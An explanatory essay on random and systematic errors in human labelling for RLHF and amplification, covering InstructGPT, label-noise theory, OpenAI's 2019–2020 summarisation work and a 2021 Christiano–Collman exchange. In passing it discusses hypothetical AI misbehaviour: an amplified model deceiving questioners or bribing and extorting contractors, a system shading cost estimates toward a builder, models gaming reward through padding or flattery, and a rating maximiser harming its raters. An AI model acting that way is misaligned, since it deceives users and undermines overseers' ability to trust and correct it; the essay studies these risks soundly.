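# Systematic and Random Errors in Human Labellers, and How to Detect Labelling That Is Worse Than Random

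## Where human labels enter training, and the claim to be examined

Data labelling means attaching judgements to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A labeller might mark which photographs show a pedestrian, write a sample reply to a customer's question, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Labellers are usually contractors, and the developer who pays them gives them written instructions. The developer hopes to receive the *intended label*, the one the developer would give after careful thought.

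Labellers miss the intended label in two ways. A *random error*, or noise, follows no pattern. Someone misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, and the next person is no more likely to make a mistake in the same place. A *systematic error* repeats predictably. For example, labellers in a hurry may take length as a sign of care and repeatedly pick the longer of two answers, even when the extra length is padding. Random errors largely cancel out over many labels, but systematic errors don't, and a model trained on them can pick up the same habit.

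The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, that systematic divergences between what contractors do and what developers want can easily be "worse than random". He added that developers can monitor these divergences, and that the divergences are still a long way from making an AI system malign, his word for a system that actively works towards something bad. Evaluating these claims requires knowing where human labels enter training.

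### From a contractor's judgement to a model's behaviour

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing a text but often ignored what the user wanted, and trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling firm ScaleAI, choosing people who did well on a screening test.

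The contractors began by writing example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts. This training also teaches the model to copy any errors in the answers.

Next, labellers judged the model's own answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is an efficient way to collect data, but comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the model they trained on them overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to treating each ranking as one unit.

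That model was the *reward model*. Its job is to predict which response a labeller would prefer. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), and the difference between two such scores gives a probability:

P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include the intended label, so if labellers favour longer answers, the best-fitting scores will rise with length.

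In the last step, the language model wrote responses to prompts from a further set of about 31,000, which had no human labels. The reward model scored these responses in place of the labellers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. A penalty kept it close to the version that had imitated the example answers, because a model optimized too strongly for a learned score can exploit the score's mistakes.

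This gives labels a large influence on the model. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Mistakes in the labels have the same influence. Since labellers also judged that comparison, any taste they shared could have shaped the model in training and then improved its results in the test.

It is hard to tell from the paper how much of the labelling was wrong. Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about the same as the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. But labellers who share a bias, such as a preference for padded answers, will also agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% on labellers whose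 choices had been in the training data. So most of what the reward models learned was common to the labellers. Some of it was presumably good judgement and some of it shared error, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two.

The intended label can change within a project. While collecting training data, the researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluations, they asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because that was what they really cared about. A labeller who favoured a helpful answer to a dangerous request would have been following the training priorities but not the evaluation priorities. In such cases, the developer's own instructions cause the gap between the labels and what the developer wants.

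### H and amplification

InstructGPT's labellers could read an answer and form an opinion of it. Some tasks are too large for that, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train models on them. A human expert, H, can put questions to several copies of the model in training, X. X then learns from the answers that H and the copies produce together, much as it would learn from H alone. This is called *amplification*. The relevant variant here is imitative amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that same model.

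Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgement may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how each design turns out takes a decade or so. H instead asks copies of X which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then weighs the answers and reaches a verdict. The cost question can be split again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and a copy of X can estimate construction costs by looking for comparable projects. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for a cheaper line, and Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these from H along the way.

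At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. X then learns to copy the answers to easy questions. H can use X's help with those to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of H would say. Christiano calls the idealised version HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on.

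H's habits matter a good deal in such a scheme because, in the 2018 design, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and this model generates most of the training data. If H tends to forget maintenance when comparing costs, the model can learn to omit it too, and will then do so in every cost question, at every level of the breakdown. The paper's experiments cannot show how bad this gets, because they involved no human. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and replaced H with a hand-written algorithm that never got tired or took a shortcut. X learned the tasks almost as fast as it did from the correct answers.

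### The question and answer of 2021

The question-and-answer session ran on 30 April and 1 May 2021. Christiano had recently left OpenAI, where he had managed the alignment team. He is also a co-author of the InstructGPT paper. A participant, Joe Collman, asked about the motives of the people inside an amplification scheme.

Collman worried that any H cares about some things more than about the task at hand. In training, H may always try to give a good direct answer, but the model that best predicts H's answers will have to account for H's enthusiasm, effort and frustration, and for what else H could be doing with the time. Once the system is powerful, answering a small question could mean giving up something far more valuable. A faithful imitation of H might then do what H would do in that position, such as volunteer more valuable information or deceive the questioner for the questioner's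 own good. Collman doubted that choosing better people would help, and predicted that "every H would have their price", especially the rational and altruistic ones whom a developer would most want to amplify.

Christiano answered that he mostly didn't see this as a major issue, though he wasn't sure exactly where he disagreed. He described H as a process that developers run, with outside contractors, discussions about what the labels should reflect, and further discussions when people disagree, rather than a lone human cut off from the world. The InstructGPT project fits that description fairly well, since its researchers trained new labellers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Christiano also didn't expect H to face situations unlike anything in training, because developers would keep collecting human data on the kinds of question that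 matter. If a model started using its outputs to bribe or extort the contractors, the developers would flag that model and coach the contractors. In his picture, H makes few large value judgements because it mainly helps to construct a process that responds sensibly to evidence.

He did concede that contractors whom nobody can monitor "will sometimes do a sloppy job", and soon after made the remark about systematic divergences. He wrote that he and his colleagues think a lot about errors that aren't noise. He thought such errors could easily be "worse than random", and added in parentheses that developers can watch for this. But he saw "a lot of room between that and 'undermines benignness.'"

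Christiano had run this kind of work, which is a reason to take his remark seriously. But it was one sentence in a session of about 80 questions, he gave no data to support it, and elsewhere in the session he called all his thoughts there half-baked. Collman thanked him but still felt that a significant issue remained.

### Benign, malign and the grades of error

"Benignness" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In an earlier discussion of his research, Christiano explained that malign "just means 'actively optimizing for something bad'". He said that a benign system, one that isn't doing this, could still do terrible damage through incompetence, even "blowing up the world". He compared a benign AI to a window, which has no harmful aim but won't protect anyone from what comes through it. Elsewhere he described a malign failure as one in which the system still behaves competently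 but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal, and he admitted that the line between benign and malign failures is not always clear.

So the last part of the 2021 remark means only that ordinary labelling errors would not readily produce a system that competently works against people. It is consistent with bad labels producing a poor or even dangerous system.

The remark implies three grades of error, and the transit example can illustrate them. Say that labellers are comparing two cost estimates.

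- **Noise.** One labeller misreads a figure and picks the worse estimate. The next labeller doesn't.
- **Systematic divergence.** Labellers as a group lean towards whichever estimate has more decimal places, because precision looks like care. The model learns to supply decimals.
- **Errors that threaten benignness.** Something in the labels leads the trained system to adopt an aim of its own, such as steering the contract to a particular builder, and it shades its estimates to get there.

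Two different properties separate these grades. Systematic divergence differs from noise in having a pattern, which one can look for in the labels themselves. Whether it threatens benignness depends on what the trained system is aiming at. A model that has learned to favour decimal places is wrong in a predictable way, and more labels of the same sort will make it more wrong without giving it a plan. Christiano is optimistic for a similar reason, since most of the errors H might make don't seem to him to contribute to large-scale goal-directed behaviour. He and Collman disagree about whether that holds for every kind of pattern.

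### What "worse than random" can mean

The phrase has two readings, and they come apart in practice.

On one reading, "worse than random" describes *below-chance labelling*, where labels match the intended label less often than guessing would. With two answers to choose from, guessing is right half the time, so any accuracy under 50% is below chance. A good overall average can easily hide this. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 900 of 1,000 comparisons. Labellers who favour longer answers get 80% of those right, but only 30% of the other 100, where the worse answer is longer. They match the intended label in 750 of the 1,000 comparisons, yet do worse than guessing on that second *slice* (a subset of the data picked out by some feature, here that the worse answer is longer).

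On the other reading, the phrase describes errors that are *more harmful than noise*, meaning that they damage the trained model more than the same number of random errors would. Labelling can contain such errors even if it is better than chance everywhere. If labellers in the example instead get 60% right on the awkward 100 comparisons, they do better than chance on every slice. But a simple reward model that gives points for quality and length will still learn to reward length. By the formula above, an 80% preference corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points and a 60% preference to a lead of about 0.4. To produce both leads, the model must give roughly 0.9 points for being better and 0.5 for being longer. The final model will then earn reward by padding its answers. If the same 220 errors had been spread evenly across all 1,000 comparisons, the reward model would have given no points for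 length.

Labelling that is far below chance can also do little harm. For example, labellers might get nearly every question about an obscure tax form wrong, but this would barely affect a model that rarely has to handle the form.

Christiano didn't say whether he meant that labels are right less often than chance or that their errors do more harm than noise. He was contrasting errors with noise, which slightly favours the second reading, but the wording allows either. The reading affects what the monitoring he mentions in parentheses would require. A developer with some *trusted labels*, made by the developer or by vetted experts, can detect below-chance labelling by counting how often the labels match the trusted ones in each slice of the data. Counting matches isn't enough to find out whether errors do more harm than noise, because the harm appears in the model trained on them.

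## What random and systematic errors each do to a trained model

How much labelling errors harm a model depends largely on how they are distributed. Errors spread evenly over the data weaken the signal in the labels, but errors concentrated on one kind of input can reverse that signal for those inputs.

### The effect of a flipped label

Let y(x) be the intended label for an input x, written as +1 or −1. In a comparison, +1 could mean that the first answer is better. Suppose a labeller gives the opposite label with probability η(x), where η is the Greek letter eta. The average label for x is then

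E[label | x] = (1 − η(x)) · y(x) + η(x) · (−y(x)) = (1 − 2η(x)) · y(x)

Labelling errors multiply the intended signal by 1 − 2η(x), where η(x) is the probability that the labeller gets example x wrong. A labeller who is wrong 10% of the time passes on 80% of the signal, and one who is wrong 30% of the time passes on 40%. At 50% no signal is left, and above 50% the factor is negative, so the average label points to the wrong answer.

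With random error, η is the same for every input. As long as it is below one half, the signal shrinks by the same factor everywhere and never changes direction. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the matching result for a whole model, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988. Take a model that is wrong on a share R of inputs. It can disagree with a noisy label because the model is wrong and the label right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or because the model is right and the label wrong, which has probability η(1 − R). These add up to

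η + (1 − 2η)R

At η = 0.3, a model with a 5% error rate disagrees with 32% of the labels, and a model with a 20% error rate disagrees with 38%. The noise narrows the gap from 15 points to 6, but the more accurate model still agrees with more of the labels.

Detecting the narrower gap takes more data. The random fluctuation in an average of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so a signal 0.4 times as strong needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels to stand out equally well. Diochnos's formula for a sufficient number of labels contains the same factor, 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. The factor reaches 25 at η = 0.4 and 100 at η = 0.45. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise in preference labels between 5% and 20%, which gives a factor of about 1.2 to 2.8. If those errors are random, a developer can make up for them by buying up to three times as many labels.

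Systematic error makes η(x) vary from input to input. Wherever it exceeds one half, the model learns the reverse of the intended label, and more labels of the same kind reinforce the mistake. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) bounds the resulting extra error using a measure of the signal left in the labels at each input. With two labels and a clear right answer, the measure is 1 − 2η(x), with negative values counted as zero. If it falls below some chosen level on a share b of inputs, fitting the labels with no allowance for noise adds at most b to the error rate, plus a term that shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. In the worst case, no method that has only these labels can get the extra error below b/2, because it can do no better than guess on those inputs. So if labellers are usually wrong on a fifth of inputs, more labelling by the same people cannot guarantee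 an error rate below 10%. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) had already found a similar lower bound, proportional to the noise level.

### Why a bigger vote can make labels worse

Developers often ask several labellers about each item and keep the majority answer. This removes random errors quickly but reinforces errors that labellers share. Suppose labellers are right with probability 0.9 on 80% of items and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, perhaps because those items include padded answers that look thorough. On any given item, labellers err independently of each other.

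| Labellers per item | Majority right on the 80% | Majority right on the 20% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% |
| 21 | almost 100% | 2.6% | 80.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy rises from 78% to a peak of 82.6% with five labellers, then falls towards 80% as more are added. All of the improvement at five labellers comes from the easier items. On the difficult items, the error rate rises from 70% to 84%, and on more than half of them at least four of the five labellers agree on the wrong answer. This is a problem for any method that estimates labellers' accuracy from how often they agree.

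A trained model takes a similar vote even if each item has only one label, because it pools evidence from items with similar features. Given enough data, a model that can tell the easy items from the difficult ones will be right on all the easy items and wrong on all the difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, compared with the single labeller's 78%, but it does worse than that labeller on the difficult fifth. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to apply one rule to every item. It learns the intended rule, which 78% of the labels support, and gets everything right. In this idealised case, a more capable model copies a systematic error that a simpler one would have averaged away.

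### The standard classes of label noise

Theorists sort label noise by what the chance of an error depends on.

| Class | What the chance of error depends on | What theory offers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing: the same rate applies everywhere | Below 50%, fitting the noisy labels still leads to the best model, given enough of them |
| Class-dependent | The intended label | A correction works if the rates for the two classes add up to less than 1 and the developer can estimate them |
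| Input-dependent | The content of the item | The intended label is recoverable where the rate is below 50%; elsewhere some error remains |
| Adversarial | An opponent's decisions | The harm depends on whether the opponent can choose which items to corrupt |

Class-dependent noise can make the labels for one class worse than chance and still be correctable. For example, labellers who check answers for dangerous content might miss 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Most dangerous answers are then labelled "safe", so a model that predicts the more likely label will label every answer safe. But dangerous answers are still flagged more often than safe ones, at 40% compared with 10%. A developer who knows these rates can recover the intended labels by classifying an answer as dangerous whenever the model's predicted chance of a flag exceeds, say, 25%.

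Input-dependent noise is closest to the case Christiano described, but much of the theory about it excludes inputs on which labellers are wrong more than half the time. Diochnos explains that the widely used Massart model lets the error rate vary between inputs but caps it below one half. That fits a specialist who finds some cases harder than others but always does at least a little better than chance, but not labellers who go by length, who do worse than chance on some slices of the data. Zhu and colleagues' result is useful here because it allows such slices.

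Adversarial label noise is more harmful when the opponent can choose which items to corrupt. Suppose an opponent gets access to a random 30% of the labels and may flip any of them or leave them alone. Diochnos shows that a learner who picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels needs no more data than if all 30% were flipped, because each label the opponent leaves alone helps the intended rule at least as much as any rival. Diochnos also gives an example in which the opponent chooses the items, flipping just over half of the labels in one region of the data and leaving the rest alone. Corrupting slightly more than 5% of all labels this way can make the model wrong on at least 10% of inputs. The same number of random flips would leave no lasting error, given enough data.

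Labellers who share a bad habit have no wish to sabotage anything, but their errors also pile up in one region.

### The image-classification experiments of 2017

The best-known evidence that models tolerate bad labels comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained networks to classify images from the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and the harder ImageNet. They kept the correctly labelled images, added increasing numbers of wrongly or randomly labelled ones, and then tested the networks on correctly labelled images.

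In the uniform-noise test on digits, there were 100 random labels for every good one, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, barely more than the 10.1 that guessing would produce. A small convolutional network, a standard design for images, still reached 91% accuracy, while a much simpler single-layer network reached 40%. On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 85% with ten random labels per good one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per good one, the right category was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

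The networks could do this because the task had many wrong answers and the errors were spread across them. If a set of digit images has 20 random labels for every good one, about 86% of the labels are wrong, but the right digit gets roughly 14% of them and each wrong digit only about 9.5%. The right digit only has to be more common than each wrong digit, so it doesn't need a majority. In a comparison of two answers, there is only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than 50% of the labels.

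Rolnick and colleagues traced the effect to cancellation during training. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, leaving a small adjustment in the right direction. Larger batches helped, and so did more data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 good labels when there were ten bad ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. These conditions were favourable because adding noise never reduced the number of good labels. A developer with a fixed budget loses a good label for every bad one, and the researchers note that clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones.

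Rolnick and colleagues also tested biased noise on the digits, with 20 noisy labels for each good one. They gradually made the wrong labels favour particular digits, trying the digits that the network most often confused with the right one, those it least often confused with it, and digits in random order. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the right label was even slightly more common than any wrong one. When the most common wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from around 90% to roughly 50%, about what one would expect from a tie between two labels.

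In these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on anything else about the image. The experiments therefore did not test errors such as calling a 1 a 7 if it has a crossbar, which are the kind that most concern someone hiring labellers. Rolnick and colleagues also limited their conclusions to noise that no adversary had designed.

### What the experiments imply about human raters

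In *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best possible prediction of their ratings will therefore include those errors, so any model that learns the ratings faithfully will give its highest scores to some answers that people approve of only by mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that learned the ratings perfectly, and then maximised them perfectly, would kill the people giving them.

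Others cite Rolnick and colleagues' results against Yudkowsky's argument. They say that if a network can learn digits from data in which most labels are wrong, biased ratings should cause at most a small loss of performance. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the correct label in those experiments was always the most common or tied for most common, and that accuracy collapsed when there was a tie. This suggests that a network will learn the wrong label wherever people choose it most often.

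Optimists can fairly reply that a pattern in the labellers' mistakes needn't appear in the model's answers. When many, but not most, images of a 1 were labelled as a 7, the networks mostly didn't repeat the error, even though it was also regular and easy to describe.

That reply works for a classifier, which outputs only its top choice. A network trained on data in which one in five 1s is labelled 7 will tend to give 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, but its answer will still be 1. A reward model passes on much more than a top choice, because the language model trains on its scores. Errors in a minority of labels can therefore change what the language model writes, which is how labellers who beat chance on every slice in the earlier example could still train a reward model to favour length.

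Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether a model learns its raters' errors. A good predictor of ratings will reproduce the raters' regular errors, and the image experiments give little reason to think otherwise. His conclusion about extinction also assumes a system that searches for high scores so thoroughly that it finds the worst errors and acts on them. The optimists point out that the penalty for straying from the starting model, which learned from ordinary human text, prevents perfect maximisation. Experiments on digits can't settle how rare the errors would have to be for safety, a separate question that Christiano has explored with an overseer that fails 1% of the time.

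### Errors made by real people

Random flips are easy to generate, so researchers have often used them to test whether a method can cope with bad labels. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, checked whether random flips are a fair substitute for human mistakes. Their data was 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts, and later crowdworkers, had labelled each word's part of speech. They used the crowdworkers' disagreements with the experts as realistic errors.

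Chong and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with wrong ones, trained a language model on the result and tested it against the experts' labels. Uniform and class-dependent errors did little damage, much as in the image experiments. When the errors came from people, accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. They explain that people's mistakes depend on the text being labelled, so the model can learn the features that misled people.

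Chong and colleagues also scored the models on test data containing the same kind of errors. With the more realistic human errors, those scores appeared to improve while true accuracy declined. A developer who sets aside some of the contractors' labels for testing could therefore mistake a decline in accuracy for progress.

The tweets also show that voting has limits on real data. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label on about 20% of words. Some of these differences may come from tagging conventions that crowdworkers were never taught, rather than from carelessness, but the developer still receives labels that differ from the ones intended. The size of the effect may not carry over to judging long answers, which is a much harder task than tagging words.

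### Feature-dependent errors in preference learning

Researchers who train models on comparisons have recently begun to study errors of this kind, which they call feature-dependent noise. Besides the bias towards longer answers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labellers preferring fluent wrong answers to correct ones, and labellers' standards drifting over time. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method in which the chance of a flipped preference depends on the content of the two answers. The method assumes that the labeller judges soundly and that something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, then corrupts the label. That assumption fits a tired labeller who loses track of long answers better than one who sincerely prefers padding, because the second labeller's judgement is itself at fault.

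Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared such errors with uniform ones. They trained simulated robots to walk or run using comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program that knew the true rewards supplied the preferences, and the researchers reversed between 10% and 40% of them. They chose which to reverse at random or by a rule, such as picking pairs of movements that looked alike, pairs that the reward model scored almost equally, or a mixture of the two. They used RIME, a learning method designed to filter out wrong labels.

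At 10% noise, the rule-based errors led to worse performance than uniform ones in 83% of cases. One large difference came with 30% of preferences reversed, when a two-legged running robot averaged 473 points under uniform errors and 182 when the errors fell on the pairs that the reward model found hardest to separate. But every exception at 10% came from one of the three robots, a walker. At 30% noise, the walker earned 625 points under one kind of rule-based error and 363 under uniform errors. Each average came from only five runs, and results varied a good deal between runs, so the direction of the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

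The comparison also depends on the method used. RIME identifies labels as bad when they strongly contradict its current reward model. Random flips often produce such contradictions, but flips on close calls do not. When the errors followed a rule, methods with no filter frequently did better than RIME. Part of the extra harm may therefore come from using a filter designed for a different kind of error.

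Li and colleagues also found that systematic errors can be nearly harmless. They used preferences from a small vision-language model to train a learner to balance a pole on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, yet the learner scored −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform errors at the same rate (scores nearer zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes involved pairs of images that looked almost the same, so getting them backwards taught the learner little that was false. Systematic errors weren't always less harmful than uniform ones, though. With a larger model that was wrong only 7% of the time, the learner scored −158, against −22 under uniform errors, although the researchers ran the larger models only once.

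The harm done by a systematic error depends on how often it occurs and how much the affected comparisons matter. Errors on close calls may each do little harm, but they are the hardest to detect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a limit on how well they can be detected. If the true difference in score between two answers, d, is known, and the single label on them is as likely as not to have been reversed, the best possible guess about whether it was reversed will be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). That is about 12% for a lead of two points and 50% for a tie.

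In practice the true scores are unknown, so the trustworthy labels have to be inferred. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight w, which is 1 for a trustworthy label, ½ for an uninformative one and 0 for a reversed one. The probability of the observed labels doesn't change if one reverses every preference in the model and replaces each w with 1 − w. The labels are therefore equally compatible with labellers who are mostly right and with labellers who are mostly wrong. Luo and colleagues choose between the two by starting from a model fitted to the labels as given, which in effect assumes that most of them are right. A developer who makes the same assumption about a slice of the data in which most labellers prefer the padded answer will trust the wrong labels and reverse the right ones.

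## Writing the instructions and collecting trusted labels

Labels alone can't show whether most labellers are right, so a developer has to settle the intended label some other way, preferably before labelling starts. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement. A developer defines a concept, such as a good summary, turns the definition into instructions, collects the labels, and then checks whether they are reliable and valid. Labels are reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if they capture the concept the developer had in mind. Agreement between labellers is evidence only that the labels are reliable.

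OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and tried to fix it in 2020. Christiano co-wrote the papers on both projects and led the 2020 team, so he had seen systematic divergence first-hand before his 2021 remark.

### The copying summariser of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions for Reddit posts were a few lines long. A good summary was "useful and a good summary in general", stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers added about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. The instructions did not mention summaries that copy whole sentences from the original.

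After training on 60,000 labels, the model was what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, choosing them for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

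Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and found that 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with six of each for the original GPT-2. A careful labeller who penalised inaccuracy, as instructed, would often have rewarded copying. But OpenAI's account of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), says that this doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were also accurate, and conveyed the overall message better. They suggested that labellers also wanted to work quickly, and it takes much less time to see that a summary is copied than to judge whether it is good.

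To check the freelancers' work, Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and hid these among the ordinary work. Freelancers who did badly on the hidden items lost access to the project. In addition, 5% of all queries were each answered by five different people. Two of the researchers later labelled 100 of these queries, which gave the following rates of agreement.

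| Who picked the same option out of four | Cheerful story continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On a separate task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, labellers matched the researchers a little more often than they matched each other, as expected if they understood the task but made scattered mistakes. On Reddit summaries, they matched each other more often than they matched the researchers, as expected if they shared a habit. This evidence is weak because the margins of error are as large as five points, and the paper's main text gives agreement rates between researchers and labellers of 38% and 46%, which contradict the table in its appendix.

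These checks were poorly suited to catching the copying habit. If Scale's trusted labellers took the same shortcut, copying would have been marked correct on the hidden items. The researchers' own sample came only from the original GPT-2, and only about 4% of the sentences in that model's Reddit summaries were copies, so the sample contained very little of the material that labellers were misjudging. Labels also went into training about half an hour after the model produced the summaries, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

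### Closer work with labellers in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to bring labellers' judgements closer to their own. They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers and discussed their disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post.

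New labellers went through paid training, where for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush, and they answered questions in a chat room and on video calls. Labellers had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, because a reader who already knows the story can easily miss an ambiguity. The researchers now collected labels in large batches, so they had time to inspect the labels before training a model on them.

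Labellers chose between two summaries, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. The least proficient labellers agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and the most proficient agreed with them on about 85% of the easiest. The average for the training data was 73%. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On comparisons that several people had labelled, taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

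The 2019 agreement rates look lower partly because labellers then had four options. A fairer comparison rescales each rate so that guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. On this scale, agreement between a researcher and a labeller judging Reddit summaries was 17% in 2019 (28% if the main text is right) and 46% in 2020. Agreement between two researchers was 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020. The comparisons weren't equally difficult in the two years, but labellers seem to have roughly caught up with the researchers.

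The improvement from voting suggests that much of the remaining disagreement was noise. If every comparison has one right answer and everyone errs independently, then researchers, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, would each be right about 84% of the time, and labellers about 82%. The majority of three labellers would then match a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed. A widespread habit that labellers shared and researchers didn't would have lowered the observed figure, but a habit confined to a small part of the data could have gone unnoticed.

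When researchers had discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may be due to deference, but it suggests that one researcher's quick judgement is an unreliable standard for assessing labellers.

The 2020 models did not become copiers, and by one measure of overlap with the original post, the larger model copied slightly less than a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Better labels may be part of the reason, but Stiennon and colleagues also made other changes, including starting from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. In 2019, starting that way had reduced whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%, with no change in how labellers worked. Neither project compared the old and new labelling methods directly, so it is unclear how much the closer supervision contributed.

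The new method didn't remove every systematic error either. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time.

High agreement with the researchers doesn't show that the researchers are right. In 2020, labellers again preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers read a sample of the judgements and agreed with the labellers. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had favoured the copied sentences by a wide margin. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. A year earlier, an overlapping team had thought the human-written summaries better and blamed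 the labellers' haste. For news articles, some of the supposed labelling error may have been the researchers' own. Haste holds up better as an explanation for Reddit posts, where the 2020 labellers rated simple copying poorly.

### Guidelines and trusted sets in 2025 and 2026

Developers today publish little about how they collect judgements. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He writes that developers who buy such data agree with a supplier on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases, then receive labels in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. Lambert also warns that some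 biases, such as a liking for flattery, fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give labellers, as copying did in 2019.

Some of OpenAI's current guidelines have leaked. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. The summary could help a checker see whether an odd rating came from a misread request, much as the written interpretations did in 2020. The documents also show that flattery is now an explicit concern, with contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

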